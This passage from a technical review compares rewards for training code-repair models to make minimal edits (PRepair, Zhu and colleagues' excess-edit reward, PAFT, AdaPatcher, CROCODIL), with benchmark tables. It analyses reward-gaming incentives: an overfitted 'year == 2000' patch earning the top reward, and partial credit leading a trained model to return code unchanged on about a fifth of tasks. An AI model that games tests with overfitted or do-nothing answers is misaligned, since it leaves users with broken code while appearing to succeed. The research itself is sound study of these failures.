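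Ke and colleagues say that the rewrite introduced errors, including a failure on empty text. But the original also fails on empty text, because it converts the text to a number before checking its length, and it wrongly returns −14 for −14.5 too. The rewrite is therefore an incomplete fix on ordinary inputs, but it causes no regression on them. An all-tests reward gives the rewrite nothing if any test uses a negative half, such as −14.5. FixAudit's round-1 reward would give it full credit if the target test were 14.5, because the rewrite fixes that test and breaks nothing.

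### Other languages and newer models

The tendency to make large edits carried over to a language not used in training. When Ke and colleagues trained the model on Python with GRPO and tested it on Verilog, fix_1@1 fell from 36.38% to 10.88%, and pass@1 fell from 57.12% to 48.81%. With EA-GRPO, pass@1 stayed stable on Verilog and fix_1@1 improved.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer Qwen models, using Python programs with one-line bugs and a prompt that asked for minimal edits. Under the all-tests reward, the average edit by the four-billion-parameter model grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines on the training problems. Edits on new problems changed much less, as the table shows. Precision here is the share of edited lines that the repair needed.

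| Model | Reward | Problems passed | Precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 |
| 4B | All-tests | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| 4B | EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 |
| 9B | Untrained | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 |
| 9B | All-tests | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 |
| 9B | EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 |
| 27B | Untrained | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 |
| 27B | All-tests | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 |
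| 27B | EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 |

An all-tests reward therefore does not always make edits grow as much as they did in PRepair. On new problems, edits stayed roughly as large as before, but a smaller share of their lines was necessary. The reward did not make edits small at any model size. Zhu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore likewise got much larger edits from a correctness-only reward than from one that also penalised excess changes.

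Zhan and colleagues also measured how strongly an all-tests reward encourages small edits. Among an untrained model's attempts at the same problem, the correlation between smaller edits and passing the tests was only 0.13 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model. Small edits passed slightly more often, so an all-tests reward favours them only weakly.

They also use the weak correlation to explain why EA-GRPO's pass rate was lower than the all-tests reward's, by 1.8 points at 4B and 4.6 at 9B. At 27B it was one point higher, so EA-GRPO may lower the pass rate less for models that already fix most of the bugs. Their method, PreciseCoder, rewards a model for the share of its edited lines that are necessary for the repair. At 4B and 9B, it averaged 3.0 edited lines and passed 55.3% and 62.5% of problems, close to the all-tests results. Unlike EA-GRPO, it requires a reference fix for every training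 bug.

### Injected bugs, single functions and a different gate

PRepair creates its training bugs by damaging correct programs, so most of each program is right and a small repair usually exists. But FixAudit's first attempts failed most of the hidden tests on average, and many probably needed a new algorithm. An edit penalty could do more harm in FixAudit, because the smallest correct repair may be a rewrite.

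Ke and colleagues mention three limits of their work. Edit cost is the same for one changed line in three as for ten in 30, although ten lines take longer to review. The best threshold and penalty vary with the difficulty of the dataset, and they have no automatic way to choose them. They tested only single functions and left whole files and projects to later work.

Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence on repository-level repair. They tested their 9B models, which were trained on one-line bugs, on the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The all-tests model resolved 28.1% of them, and its successful patches changed 58% more lines than the developers' patches did. EA-GRPO resolved 27.1%, and its successful patches changed 37% more lines than the developers' did. The untrained model resolved 25.9%.

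A repository patch can be large without being over-edited. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The researchers then undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests to see whether the repair still worked. On average, the repair needed 88.7% of an agent's code blocks and 86.4% of a developer's. Of the edits that the repair did not need or the benchmark did not grade, 61% were in test files and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may want.

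The result reversed under a stricter check that also compared behaviour with the developer's patch, with agents 4.5 points behind. Of the code blocks that the tests did not require, 89% changed what the program does, so they could cause regressions that no test detects. Goel and colleagues studied commercial and open models that were already trained, so their results cannot show which training rewards produced these edits.

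PRepair also did not test FixAudit's exact gate. Edits grew under PRepair's all-tests reward, and neither that reward nor FixAudit's depends on edit size, so FixAudit's gate may not keep edits small either. But FixAudit shows the model a failing test, which may help it find the faulty line, and its round-1 reward accepts partial repairs, which reduces the incentive to rewrite a program with several bugs.

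## Measuring and training minimal edits on bugs with a known smallest fix

PRepair's edit penalty compares a model's correct repairs with one another, so if every repair in a group is too large, the smallest still gets only a mild penalty. Measuring how much of an edit is unnecessary requires knowing how small the edit could have been. This is impractical in a real repository. Goel and colleagues note that finding the smallest passing patch means searching through subsets of the possible edits, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of edits. They instead use the weaker standard of GenProg's minimisation step, that every piece of the patch is necessary. A rewrite of a whole function can meet this standard if each of its lines depends on the others.

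Zhu and colleagues insert bugs into correct code themselves, so they don't have to search for a small fix. They already know that undoing the insertion is one.

### Four hundred functions with inserted bugs

The researchers took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of tasks with reference solutions and tests, and introduced bugs into each solution in one or two places. They used 14 kinds of mechanical change, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting a list index by one, swapping `max` for `min`, or reversing a sort order. They kept a damaged function only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the tasks need only one token changed, and none needs changes to more than two lines.

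For a damaged program *C*, its reference fix *G* and a model's repair *M*, the excess edit distance is

$$E(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

where *d* is the token-level distance, from 0 to 1, that the leap-year table used. A repair as small as the reference fix has an excess of 0. Zhu and colleagues average the excess over passing repairs only.

To check that this number matches what programmers care about, they showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs to the same programs, without naming the models. When a majority of the developers had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review 94.8% of the time and more faithful to the original 96.9% of the time. Cognitive complexity, a measure of added branching and nesting, matched their preferences only about 70% of the time.

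A high excess does not always mean an edit was unnecessary. In a separate check of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one annotator found needless changes in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, and could not decide about 4.

### Over-editing by leading models

The boundary error that GPT-5.4 repaired by adding 60 lines comes from this benchmark. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed the tests every time, each model's median repair added between 2 and 60 lines.

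The table shows results for six models in reasoning mode. The plain prompt ends with an instruction to fix and complete the function. The second prompt adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

| Model | Pass@1, plain | Excess, plain | Pass@1, keep original | Excess, keep original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
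| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 89.0% | 0.079 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |

Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate in the table and made the smallest edits, so correctness does not require large edits. GPT-5.5 also fixed most of the bugs, but with four times Opus 4.7's excess. Larger models did not reliably edit less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, excess under the plain prompt rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

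Across 50 model configurations, the added clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised Pass@1 by 2.3 points. Excess fell in all 50 and Pass@1 rose in 40, so models could edit less without fixing fewer bugs. The plain prompt asks models to "complete" the function, which may invite additions and could account for part of the difference. Stronger wording can reduce excess further. With a budget of three changed lines, Qwen3-14B's excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024, while its Pass@1 stayed at about 79%.

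Zhu and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label the unnecessary changes in 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could have several labels:

- Defensive generalisation (64.2%) adds validation, checks or fallbacks.
- A data-flow rewrite (63.2%) solves the whole task again instead of correcting the existing solution.
- Contract drift (34.7%) changes what the function returns or which side effects it has.
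- Feature accretion (23.6%) adds extras such as plots and reports.
- A dependency fallback (3.2%) adds backup resources or built-in data.

Contract drift is the category most relevant to regressions. In one example, a function logged processor use to a file with one record per line, and GPT-5.5 fixed the inserted bugs but also changed the output to a single array. A program that read the old log line by line would stop working, yet the repair passes every test and would earn a full all-tests reward. GPT-5.5 found contract drift in 1.6% of passing repairs that were no larger than the reference fix and in 36.4% of those with an excess of at least 0.5. Large edits therefore seem more likely to change behaviour that the tests miss, although five models that labelled a sample of the repairs agreed only moderately on this category.

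### Precision and recall of edits

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues (2026) ask language models to insert one or more bugs into correct programs, then score repairs by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the bugs that a repair fixes, and precision is the share of its edited lines that the fixes needed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both while changing ten lines, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. To check whether a model fixed a particular bug, they combine its edit for that bug with the reference fixes for the others and run the tests.

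One of the two benchmarks has 5,751 programs with single-line bugs, and the other has 484 programs with multi-line bugs, some from real repositories. The prompt includes an instruction to make minimal edits.

| Model | Bugs | Programs passing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-line | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Single-line | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
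| GPT-5.1-Codex | Single-line | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Longer | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Longer | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Longer | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |

GPT-5.5 changes more unnecessary code than Opus 4.7, as Zhu and colleagues also found. The prompt matters here too. GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20% when it wasn't asked for minimal edits. Giving models three attempts, with the tests and error messages, raised their pass rates but not their precision. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, reached only about 50% precision.

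How much over-editing a benchmark measures also depends on its bugs. In a pilot, Chai and colleagues tried mechanical bugs much like those Zhu and colleagues used, but dropped them because leading models scored at least 90% on both passing and precision.

They also inspected failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39.2% of these, the model had fixed every inserted bug and then introduced a new error that made the program fail.

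Repairs that passed the tests were usually correct. Chai and colleagues submitted 216 passing repairs that differed from the reference fix to the programming site LeetCode, which runs a larger set of hidden tests, and LeetCode accepted 212. The four rejected repairs had a mean precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones. This fits the idea that needless changes introduce errors that the original tests miss, but four cases are weak evidence.

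### A reward that ranks large repairs below failures

Zhu and colleagues next trained a model to make smaller edits. Their reward is

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if } M \text{ fails any test or cannot run} \\ 0.1 - E(M) & \text{if } M \text{ passes every test} \end{cases}$$

A passing repair with an excess of 0.3 earns −0.2, the same as a failure, and one with a larger excess earns less. In a function of 110 tokens, the benchmark's average, an excess of 0.3 means replacing about 35 tokens or adding about 50. Five leading models wrote 8,195 passing repairs for an enlarged version of the benchmark, and 2,036 of them, about a quarter, had an excess above 0.3, so the reward would score them below failed repairs.

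Applied to the leap-year function and its original five tests, the reward gives:

| Answer | Tests passed | Excess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return year == 2000` | 5 of 5 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| `return year % 200 == 0` | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| `return year % 400 == 0` | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No change | 4 of 5 | | −0.20 |
| Delete the century rule | 3 of 5 | | −0.20 |
| Rewrite that counts divisors | 5 of 5 | 0.47 | −0.37 |

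The overfitted `year == 2000` patch gets the highest reward because it is smaller than the correct fix, and the formula adds reward when the excess is negative. The correct rewrite gets the lowest. Suppose a model's four answers are the rewrite and three unmodified copies of the program. Zhu and colleagues use the group's mean reward as the baseline, so the rewrite gets an advantage of −0.13 and each copy gets +0.04. Training would then discourage the only answer that works. This reward makes it better to leave the program alone whenever the only repair a model can find is a large one, which FixAudit's first reward never does. A patch that breaks every test gets −0.2, the same as no change, so the reward does not specifically discourage damage.

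Zhu and colleagues argue against large edits because tests catch a wrong repair but not a needlessly large one, so a reviewer has to work out what changed and whether it is safe. A failed repair may therefore waste less of a person's time than a needlessly large one. Ranking the failed repair higher is also reasonable for their training data, where a small fix always exists.

Ranking some working repairs below failures is harder to defend for repair in general. Someone with a broken program would usually prefer a working rewrite to a program that is still broken, and the LeetCode check suggests that most over-edited repairs do work. Some large edits are also legitimate, like the 17 alternative fixes in the annotator's sample. A reward can favour small edits without this ordering. PRepair's penalty always leaves a correct repair far above a failed one. Zhu and colleagues could have done the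 same by multiplying the excess by 0.3, because the excess is always below 1. They report no run with a smaller weight, so the effect of the ordering is unknown.

### Results with and without the edit penalty

The training data contained 4,141 programs, each with one to ten inserted bugs. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, attempted each program 16 times per update. The main evaluation used 400 programs with 20 kinds of bug absent from training.

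| Reward | Pass@1 | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and added complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Full reward | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

With the full reward, the model solved 19 more of the 400 problems than with correctness alone, and its excess was about a quarter as large. Zhan and colleagues found that an edit penalty made their smaller models produce fewer correct repairs. Zhu and colleagues saw no such loss, probably because they made every bug by slightly changing a correct program. The correct program is then always close to the buggy one, so a model that learns to make small changes is also learning where to find it. Zhu and colleagues give this explanation for the high pass rate of the edit-only reward.

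The table has no row for the untrained model, so it does not show whether correctness-only training made edits larger or just failed to shrink them. In the appendix, the untrained model has a Pass@1 of 74.5% and an excess of 0.089, but on a different test set with exactly one bug per program. Comparing 0.089 with 0.189 would be misleading, because excess was generally lower on the one-bug set. Models trained with the full reward had an excess of 0.024 there and 0.050 in the main evaluation.

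Zhu and colleagues also repeated the training with the full reward while using LoRA to allow only a small adjustment to the model's weights. With the tightest restriction, the excess in the main evaluation was 0.166. Since this reward pushes excess down, the untrained model probably started at that level or higher. Correctness-only training therefore seems to have left edit size roughly unchanged, unlike in PRepair, where edits grew sharply.

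### Learning from examples, pairs and rewards

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of training the same model. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the reference fixes. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model write eight repairs per program and trains it on the three smallest that pass. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs the smallest passing repair with the largest and trains the model to make the smallest more likely relative to the largest. The last column shows the change in score on LiveCodeBench, which tests general programming ability.

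| Method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new kinds of bug | Excess, new kinds of bug | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to undo the kinds of inserted bugs it had seen in training. On new kinds, the model made tiny edits that usually failed. In 21.3% of its correct repairs of these new bugs, it changed fewer tokens than the reference fix, so reversing an inserted bug is not always the smallest repair.

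The other three methods passed about equally often on new bugs, but reinforcement learning produced the smallest edits and was the only one that did not reduce general ability. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with one bug per program, DPO's excess was only 0.013, but its Pass@1 was 64.0%, about ten points below the untrained model's. Reinforcement learning reached 75.3%, slightly above the untrained model.

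The evaluation of the models trained with reinforcement learning also included real Java bugs from Defects4J, each confined to a single method, although that training had used only Python.

| Model | Bugs repaired | Tokens edited | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4B, after training | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14B, before training | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14B, after training | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

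The habit of making smaller edits carried over, and the models fixed almost as many bugs as before. But training didn't help them fix more real bugs, and they fixed so few that the averages are based on a small number of patches.

### PAFT and AdaPatcher

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, teach preservation through supervised fine-tuning, without running tests during training. Standard fine-tuning gives every token of the reference fix equal importance. PAFT lines up the buggy and fixed programs, finds the tokens they share, and gives those tokens more weight. If ℓ_t is the model's error in predicting token *t*, the training loss is

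$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if token } t \text{ is copied from the buggy program} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training therefore penalises the model more for failing to copy code that should stay the same. PAFT also trains the model to predict the prompt and the buggy program, and presents the examples with the smallest fixes first.

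One Defects4J bug shows the intended effect. A loop should skip an option with a negative value, but it uses `break`, which ends the loop, instead of `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding logic and failed the tests. Standard fine-tuning produced a working repair but added an unnecessary check for empty values. The PAFT model only replaced `break` with `continue`.

Yang and colleagues trained on 1,535 pairs of buggy and fixed programs. These are their Defects4J results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with edit size measured in characters over patches that pass:

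| Version | Pass@1 | Average characters edited |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Untrained, asked for a minimal change | 8.3% | 148.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| PAFT with no extra weight on copied tokens | 8.3% | 111.2 |
| PAFT | 10.1% | 80.7 |
| PAFT with a weight of 4 | 8.2% | 106.9 |

The extra weight on copying improved both correctness and edit size, but doubling it again undid most of the gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that too much weight on copying leaves the model with too little training on edits. Asking this small model for a minimal change helped it fix more bugs but did not shrink its edits, whereas a similar request in Zhu and colleagues' study shrank edits in every configuration.

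Yang and colleagues also asked three annotators to choose between pairs of passing patches. When the measures of edit size ranked a pair differently, the annotators' choices usually matched the ranking by character-level distance, but matched the ranking by number of changed lines about as often as expected by chance. Line counts, which PRepair uses in normalised form, may therefore be a poor guide to which patch a reviewer would prefer.

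*Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaPatcher, which uses two models. The first takes a failing test and a record of how the variables changed while it ran, and marks the lines likely to be faulty. The second uses those marks to rewrite the program. Its last stage of training uses a variant of DPO to favour correct repairs with few changes over incorrect repairs with many, so each pair differs in correctness as well as size.

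Dai and colleagues measured how often a repair breaks a test that the buggy program passed, and what share of the lines in the repaired program come from the original. Their test set has 1,668 buggy Python programs that people submitted to programming contests and exercises.

| System | Passes every test | Lines kept | Breaks a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, prompted | 10.7% | 55.0% | 30.7% |
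| CodeLlama-7B, fine-tuned | 28.1% | 51.2% | 14.2% |
| AdaPatcher, CodeLlama for both steps | 32.0% | 57.2% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 62.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% |
| AdaPatcher, CodeLlama marks and GPT-4o repairs | 67.6% | 48.7% | 12.8% |

When GPT-4o worked alone, over 90% of its failed repairs broke something that had worked. When the first model marked lines for it, GPT-4o kept far more of the original code, and about 40% of its failed repairs broke something that had worked. Keeping more code does not always protect behaviour, since AdaPatcher with CodeLlama kept more lines than the fine-tuned CodeLlama but broke passing tests slightly more often.

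The preference for small edits contributed little to these results. Adding it raised the share of lines kept by 0.4 points, lowered accuracy by 0.12 points, and left the rate of broken tests at about 17%. A change to the earlier training had a much larger effect. When Dai and colleagues trained the second model only on correct marks, 26.9% of its repairs broke a passing test. Including the first model's own marks, some of them wrong, cut this to 16.7%, because the second model learned that a marked line doesn't always need changing.

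## CROCODIL: rewarding passing tests and small edits together

PRepair rewards small edits only in repairs that pass every test, as do Zhu and colleagues. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit instead, multiplying a score for small edits by a score for building and passing tests. Part of the second score comes from tests the original program already passed. A model can therefore earn a substantial reward by returning the program unchanged, and the trained model did this on about one task in five.

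The tasks are changes that developers made to real projects. Some fix bugs, while others add a feature or rename something throughout the code. The failing tests describe the requested behaviour, whether or not its absence was a bug.

### Functions written by one model and edited by another

Development teams often use several language models, so one model may have to edit a function that another wrote. To find out whether models edit another model's code more than their own, Zhong and colleagues collected pull requests (proposed code changes) from open-source projects in Rust, a compiled language. They split each pull request into changes to single functions of 20 to 200 lines and kept 2,442 functions that had tests and enough surrounding context.

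Five models then tried to write their own version of each function as it stood before the change, using a description and the surrounding code but not the developer's version. Each model had up to six rounds, or two for Claude Haiku 4.5, to correct a draft that didn't build or failed its tests. In these rounds, one copy of the model compared the draft with the developer's function and explained the error in words, and a second copy, which could not see that function, rewrote the code. The researchers discarded versions that overlapped with the original by more than half or already passed every test of the requested change, which left 1,881 tasks. Each model then made the requested change to every version, including its own.

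The table shows how much each model edited. For each task, 0 is the smallest edit any of the five models made and 1 is the largest, measured in characters after removing comments and formatting differences.

| Editor | Edit size on its own code | Edit size on other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.32 to 0.39 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
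| Olmo3 7B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

The first four are open-weight models, which anyone can download. They edited their own code less than another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. Haiku did not show this pattern. Models were also not consistently better at completing changes to their own code.

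Each model succeeded in writing a different set of functions, which weakens the comparison between its own code and other models' code. Qwen3.5 supplied 603 of the tasks and Olmo3 7B only 79, so the two groups of code also differ in what the functions do. Scaling the edits within each task reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Zhong and colleagues chose to train Olmo3 7B because it made the largest edits. None of its four comparisons was statistically significant, so its main fault was editing too much regardless of who had written the code.

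### The two parts of the reward

The first part of the reward compares the size of the model's edit with the size of the developer's. If an edit changes *c* characters and *l* lines, its size is

$$D = (c+1)(l+1)$$

With *D*_m for the model's edit and *D*_h for the developer's, the full reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m/D_h} \times \left(0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}\right)$$

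Here *b* is 1 if the code builds and 0 otherwise, *p*_old is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and *p*_new is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

The first factor adapts a method for keeping written answers short. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtracting a length penalty lets a model raise its reward by writing less, whether or not the answer is right. If the reward is instead multiplied by a length score, a wrong answer that earns 0 still earns 0 however short it is. In their experiments, subtracting the penalty made answers shorter but worse, and multiplying avoided the loss of quality.

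This protection depends on failure earning no reward, which is not the case in CROCODIL. The table applies the formula to a task where 20 tests already pass and the developer changed 59 characters on three lines, which makes *D*_h 240.

| Answer | Characters, lines changed | Size factor | Test and build score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete change, developer's size | 59, 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
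| Complete change, about twice the size | 119, 7 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Passes half of the new tests, breaks nothing | 59, 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Passes the new tests, breaks one old test | 59, 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Passes the new tests, breaks nine old tests | 29, 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| No change, builds | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No change, does not build | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

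The reward penalises regressions lightly. Breaking one of the 20 old tests lowers it by about 0.015, and a small edit that breaks nine of them gets a slightly higher reward than a complete change as large as the developer's. A do-no-harm gate would give both harmful edits a reward of 0.

Large edits lose much more because the formula multiplies characters by lines, so doubling both makes *D* about four times as large. A complete and correct change that is more than about 42% larger than the developer's in both characters and lines earns less than unchanged code that builds. Zhu and colleagues' reward also ranks some large working repairs below an unmodified program, but they measure size against a known smallest fix. The developer's edit is a rougher guide because the developer changed a different version of the function, and the model's version may need a larger change.

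Zhong and colleagues took the value 0.33 from the work on answer length, where it multiplies the ratio of an answer's length to the group's average. That ratio averages 1, whereas an edit can be many times the size of the developer's edit. On functions written by Qwen3.5, the untrained Olmo3 7B changed an average of 413 characters and 17 lines. In the example task, an edit that large would have a size factor of 0.09, so even a perfect edit of that size would earn less than a sixth of the reward for unchanged code that builds.

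### When leaving the code unchanged pays

The published formula can be used to calculate how confident a model should be before it tries to edit. This is a calculation from the formula, not a result that Zhong and colleagues report. A complete change of the developer's size earns about 0.75, and unchanged code that builds and keeps its tests earns about 0.60. If a failed attempt earns nothing and *q* is the chance of success, trying pays only if

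$$0.75\,q > 0.60, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.80$$

A model with a 70% chance of making the change correctly would get a higher expected reward by leaving the code alone. But an edit of the developer's size that builds and breaks nothing still gets a reward of 0.45, even if it passes none of the new tests. If every failed attempt were like this, attempting the change would give the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success was above 50%.

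The larger correction accounts for the unchanged code often failing to build, probably because the rest of the pull request has altered the code around it. For example, a function that uses an old type name cannot compile if the rest of the project has dropped that name. The table shows how often the trained model's no-change answers built and the threshold each rate implies if failed attempts earn nothing.

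| Author of the code | No-change answers that built | Chance of success above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 33.7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.5% | 22% |
| Olmo3 7B | 22.2% | 18% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 18.8% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% | 30% |

The published percentages convert to 375 answers that left the code unchanged, of which 120 (32%) built. Leaving the code alone therefore earns an average reward of about 0.19, and attempting an edit earns more on average if its chance of success is above about 26%. These rates come from evaluation tasks on which the model chose to change nothing, so they may differ on its training tasks.

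The average also combines tasks where the old function will still compile with tasks where it will not. A model may be able to tell which kind it has, because the prompt includes the rest of the pull request. The 80% threshold applies only if the old function will compile. Otherwise, leaving the function alone earns no reward, so any attempt is at least as good.

If most of the group does worse, GRPO can reinforce a no-change answer even where the threshold favours trying. Suppose one of eight attempts returns the function unchanged and it builds, while the other seven fail to build. The unchanged function gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If one of the seven were instead a complete change the same size as the developer's, its advantage would be +1.98, but the unchanged function would still get +1.46. Such groups were probably common early in training, since about two thirds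 of the untrained model's edits in the evaluation did not build.

### Edit size and success after training

The training set had 355 tasks from other projects, all with functions written by Qwen3.5. Olmo3 7B made eight attempts at each task in each of three passes through the data. Zhong and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one, and with the untrained model under a strict prompt, which adds ten guidelines such as preserving control flow and variable names and reverting unnecessary line changes.

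Edit sizes in this table are again scaled within each task, this time among seven editors. A change counts as complete if it passes every test.

| Author of the code | Edit size, untrained | Edit size, strict prompt | Edit size, trained | Completed, untrained | Completed, strict prompt | Completed, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 16.9% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
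| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 16.2% | 16.4% | 18.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 24.1% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 12.4% | 19.3% | 20.8% |

Training cut the average number of characters changed by between 41% and 51% on functions by the four open-weight models. The share of completed changes rose for every author except Olmo3 7B itself, where it fell by three tasks out of 79. Over all 1,881 tasks, the number completed rose from 304 to 380, and more than half of that gain came from functions by Haiku.

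An unchanged function never passes every test in this evaluation, so leaving code alone cannot explain the higher success rate. It could inflate the build rate, however, because some unchanged functions build. Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the tasks where the trained model made an edit. The trained model still had a higher build rate than the untrained model for four of the five authors, with a tie on Olmo3 7B's own functions, and it passed a larger average share of the tests for all five.

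CROCODIL includes no model trained on the test and build score alone, whereas Ke and colleagues trained one for PRepair. So the gain in success may come from the smaller edits or just from practice on this kind of task.

Smaller edits could also be a side effect of failing or doing nothing. To check this, Zhong and colleagues looked at tasks that both the trained and the untrained model completed. The trained model's scaled edit size was lower for every author, falling from 0.31 to 0.22 on functions by Qwen3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.14 on those by Olmo3.1. In characters, the average edit fell from 93 to 74 on functions by Qwen3.5 and from 157 to 106 on those by GPT-OSS, but rose from 94 to 96 on those by Olmo3.1. The untrained model's successful edits were already much smaller than its average edit, so most of the overall reduction came from tasks that at least one of the two models failed.

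The strict prompt did not reliably reduce edits. It lowered the average slightly on functions written by three models and raised it on functions by two. On tasks that the untrained model completed both with and without the guidelines, the guidelines made its edits smaller only on functions by Olmo3.1, and even there it changed more characters. The effect on success was just as uneven, with a large gain on functions by Haiku and large losses on those by Qwen3.5 and Olmo3 7B. Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot consistently solve the problem, but they tried the strict prompt on only one small model, and a similar request did reduce over-editing in Zhu and colleagues' study.

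Training improved the model's edit in one example and worsened it in another. The first task was to make a function recognise a new type of processor. The trained model added only the required case, while the untrained model also added an invented list of processor types with invalid syntax, so its code did not build. The second task was to replace the error type `LexError` with `Reject` throughout a function. The untrained model did this, but the trained model kept the old name and altered an unrelated character in the function.

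Zhong and colleagues found that the trained model often missed renames of this kind. They attribute this to the penalty on large edits, which may have taught the model to avoid changes that look minor. The formula gives the model little incentive to skip a necessary rename, because the developer's edit includes it and code that fails to build earns no reward. The model may instead have learned to make few changes in general, even where a small change was essential.

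### Why a fifth of the answers changed nothing

The trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of tasks. The rate was about 30% on functions written by Haiku and between 14% and 23% on those written by the other authors. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often the untrained model did this, so the increase due to training is unknown.

The CROCODIL paper attributes the unchanged answers to the size factor, which rewards minimal change and so makes the model more willing to leave a function alone when it does not know how to complete the request. But the size factor only multiplies the rest of the reward, so an unchanged function would earn nothing if the test and build score were 0. It earns 0.60 because it gets 0.2 for building and 0.4 for the tests that already passed. Removing each part of the formula in turn shows how much that part contributes to the threshold, assuming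 that the unchanged code builds and failed attempts earn nothing.

| Reward | No change | Complete change, developer's size | Chance of success above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CROCODIL reward | 0.60 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Without the size factor | 0.60 | 1 | 60% |
| Without credit for previously passing tests | 0.20 | 0.45 | 44% |
| Without that credit or credit for building | 0 | 0.30 | 0% |

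Removing the credit for previously passing tests lowers the threshold more than removing the size factor does. If that credit and the credit for building are both removed, the size factor gives a model no reason to leave code unchanged. The size factor therefore strengthens an incentive that the partial credit creates.

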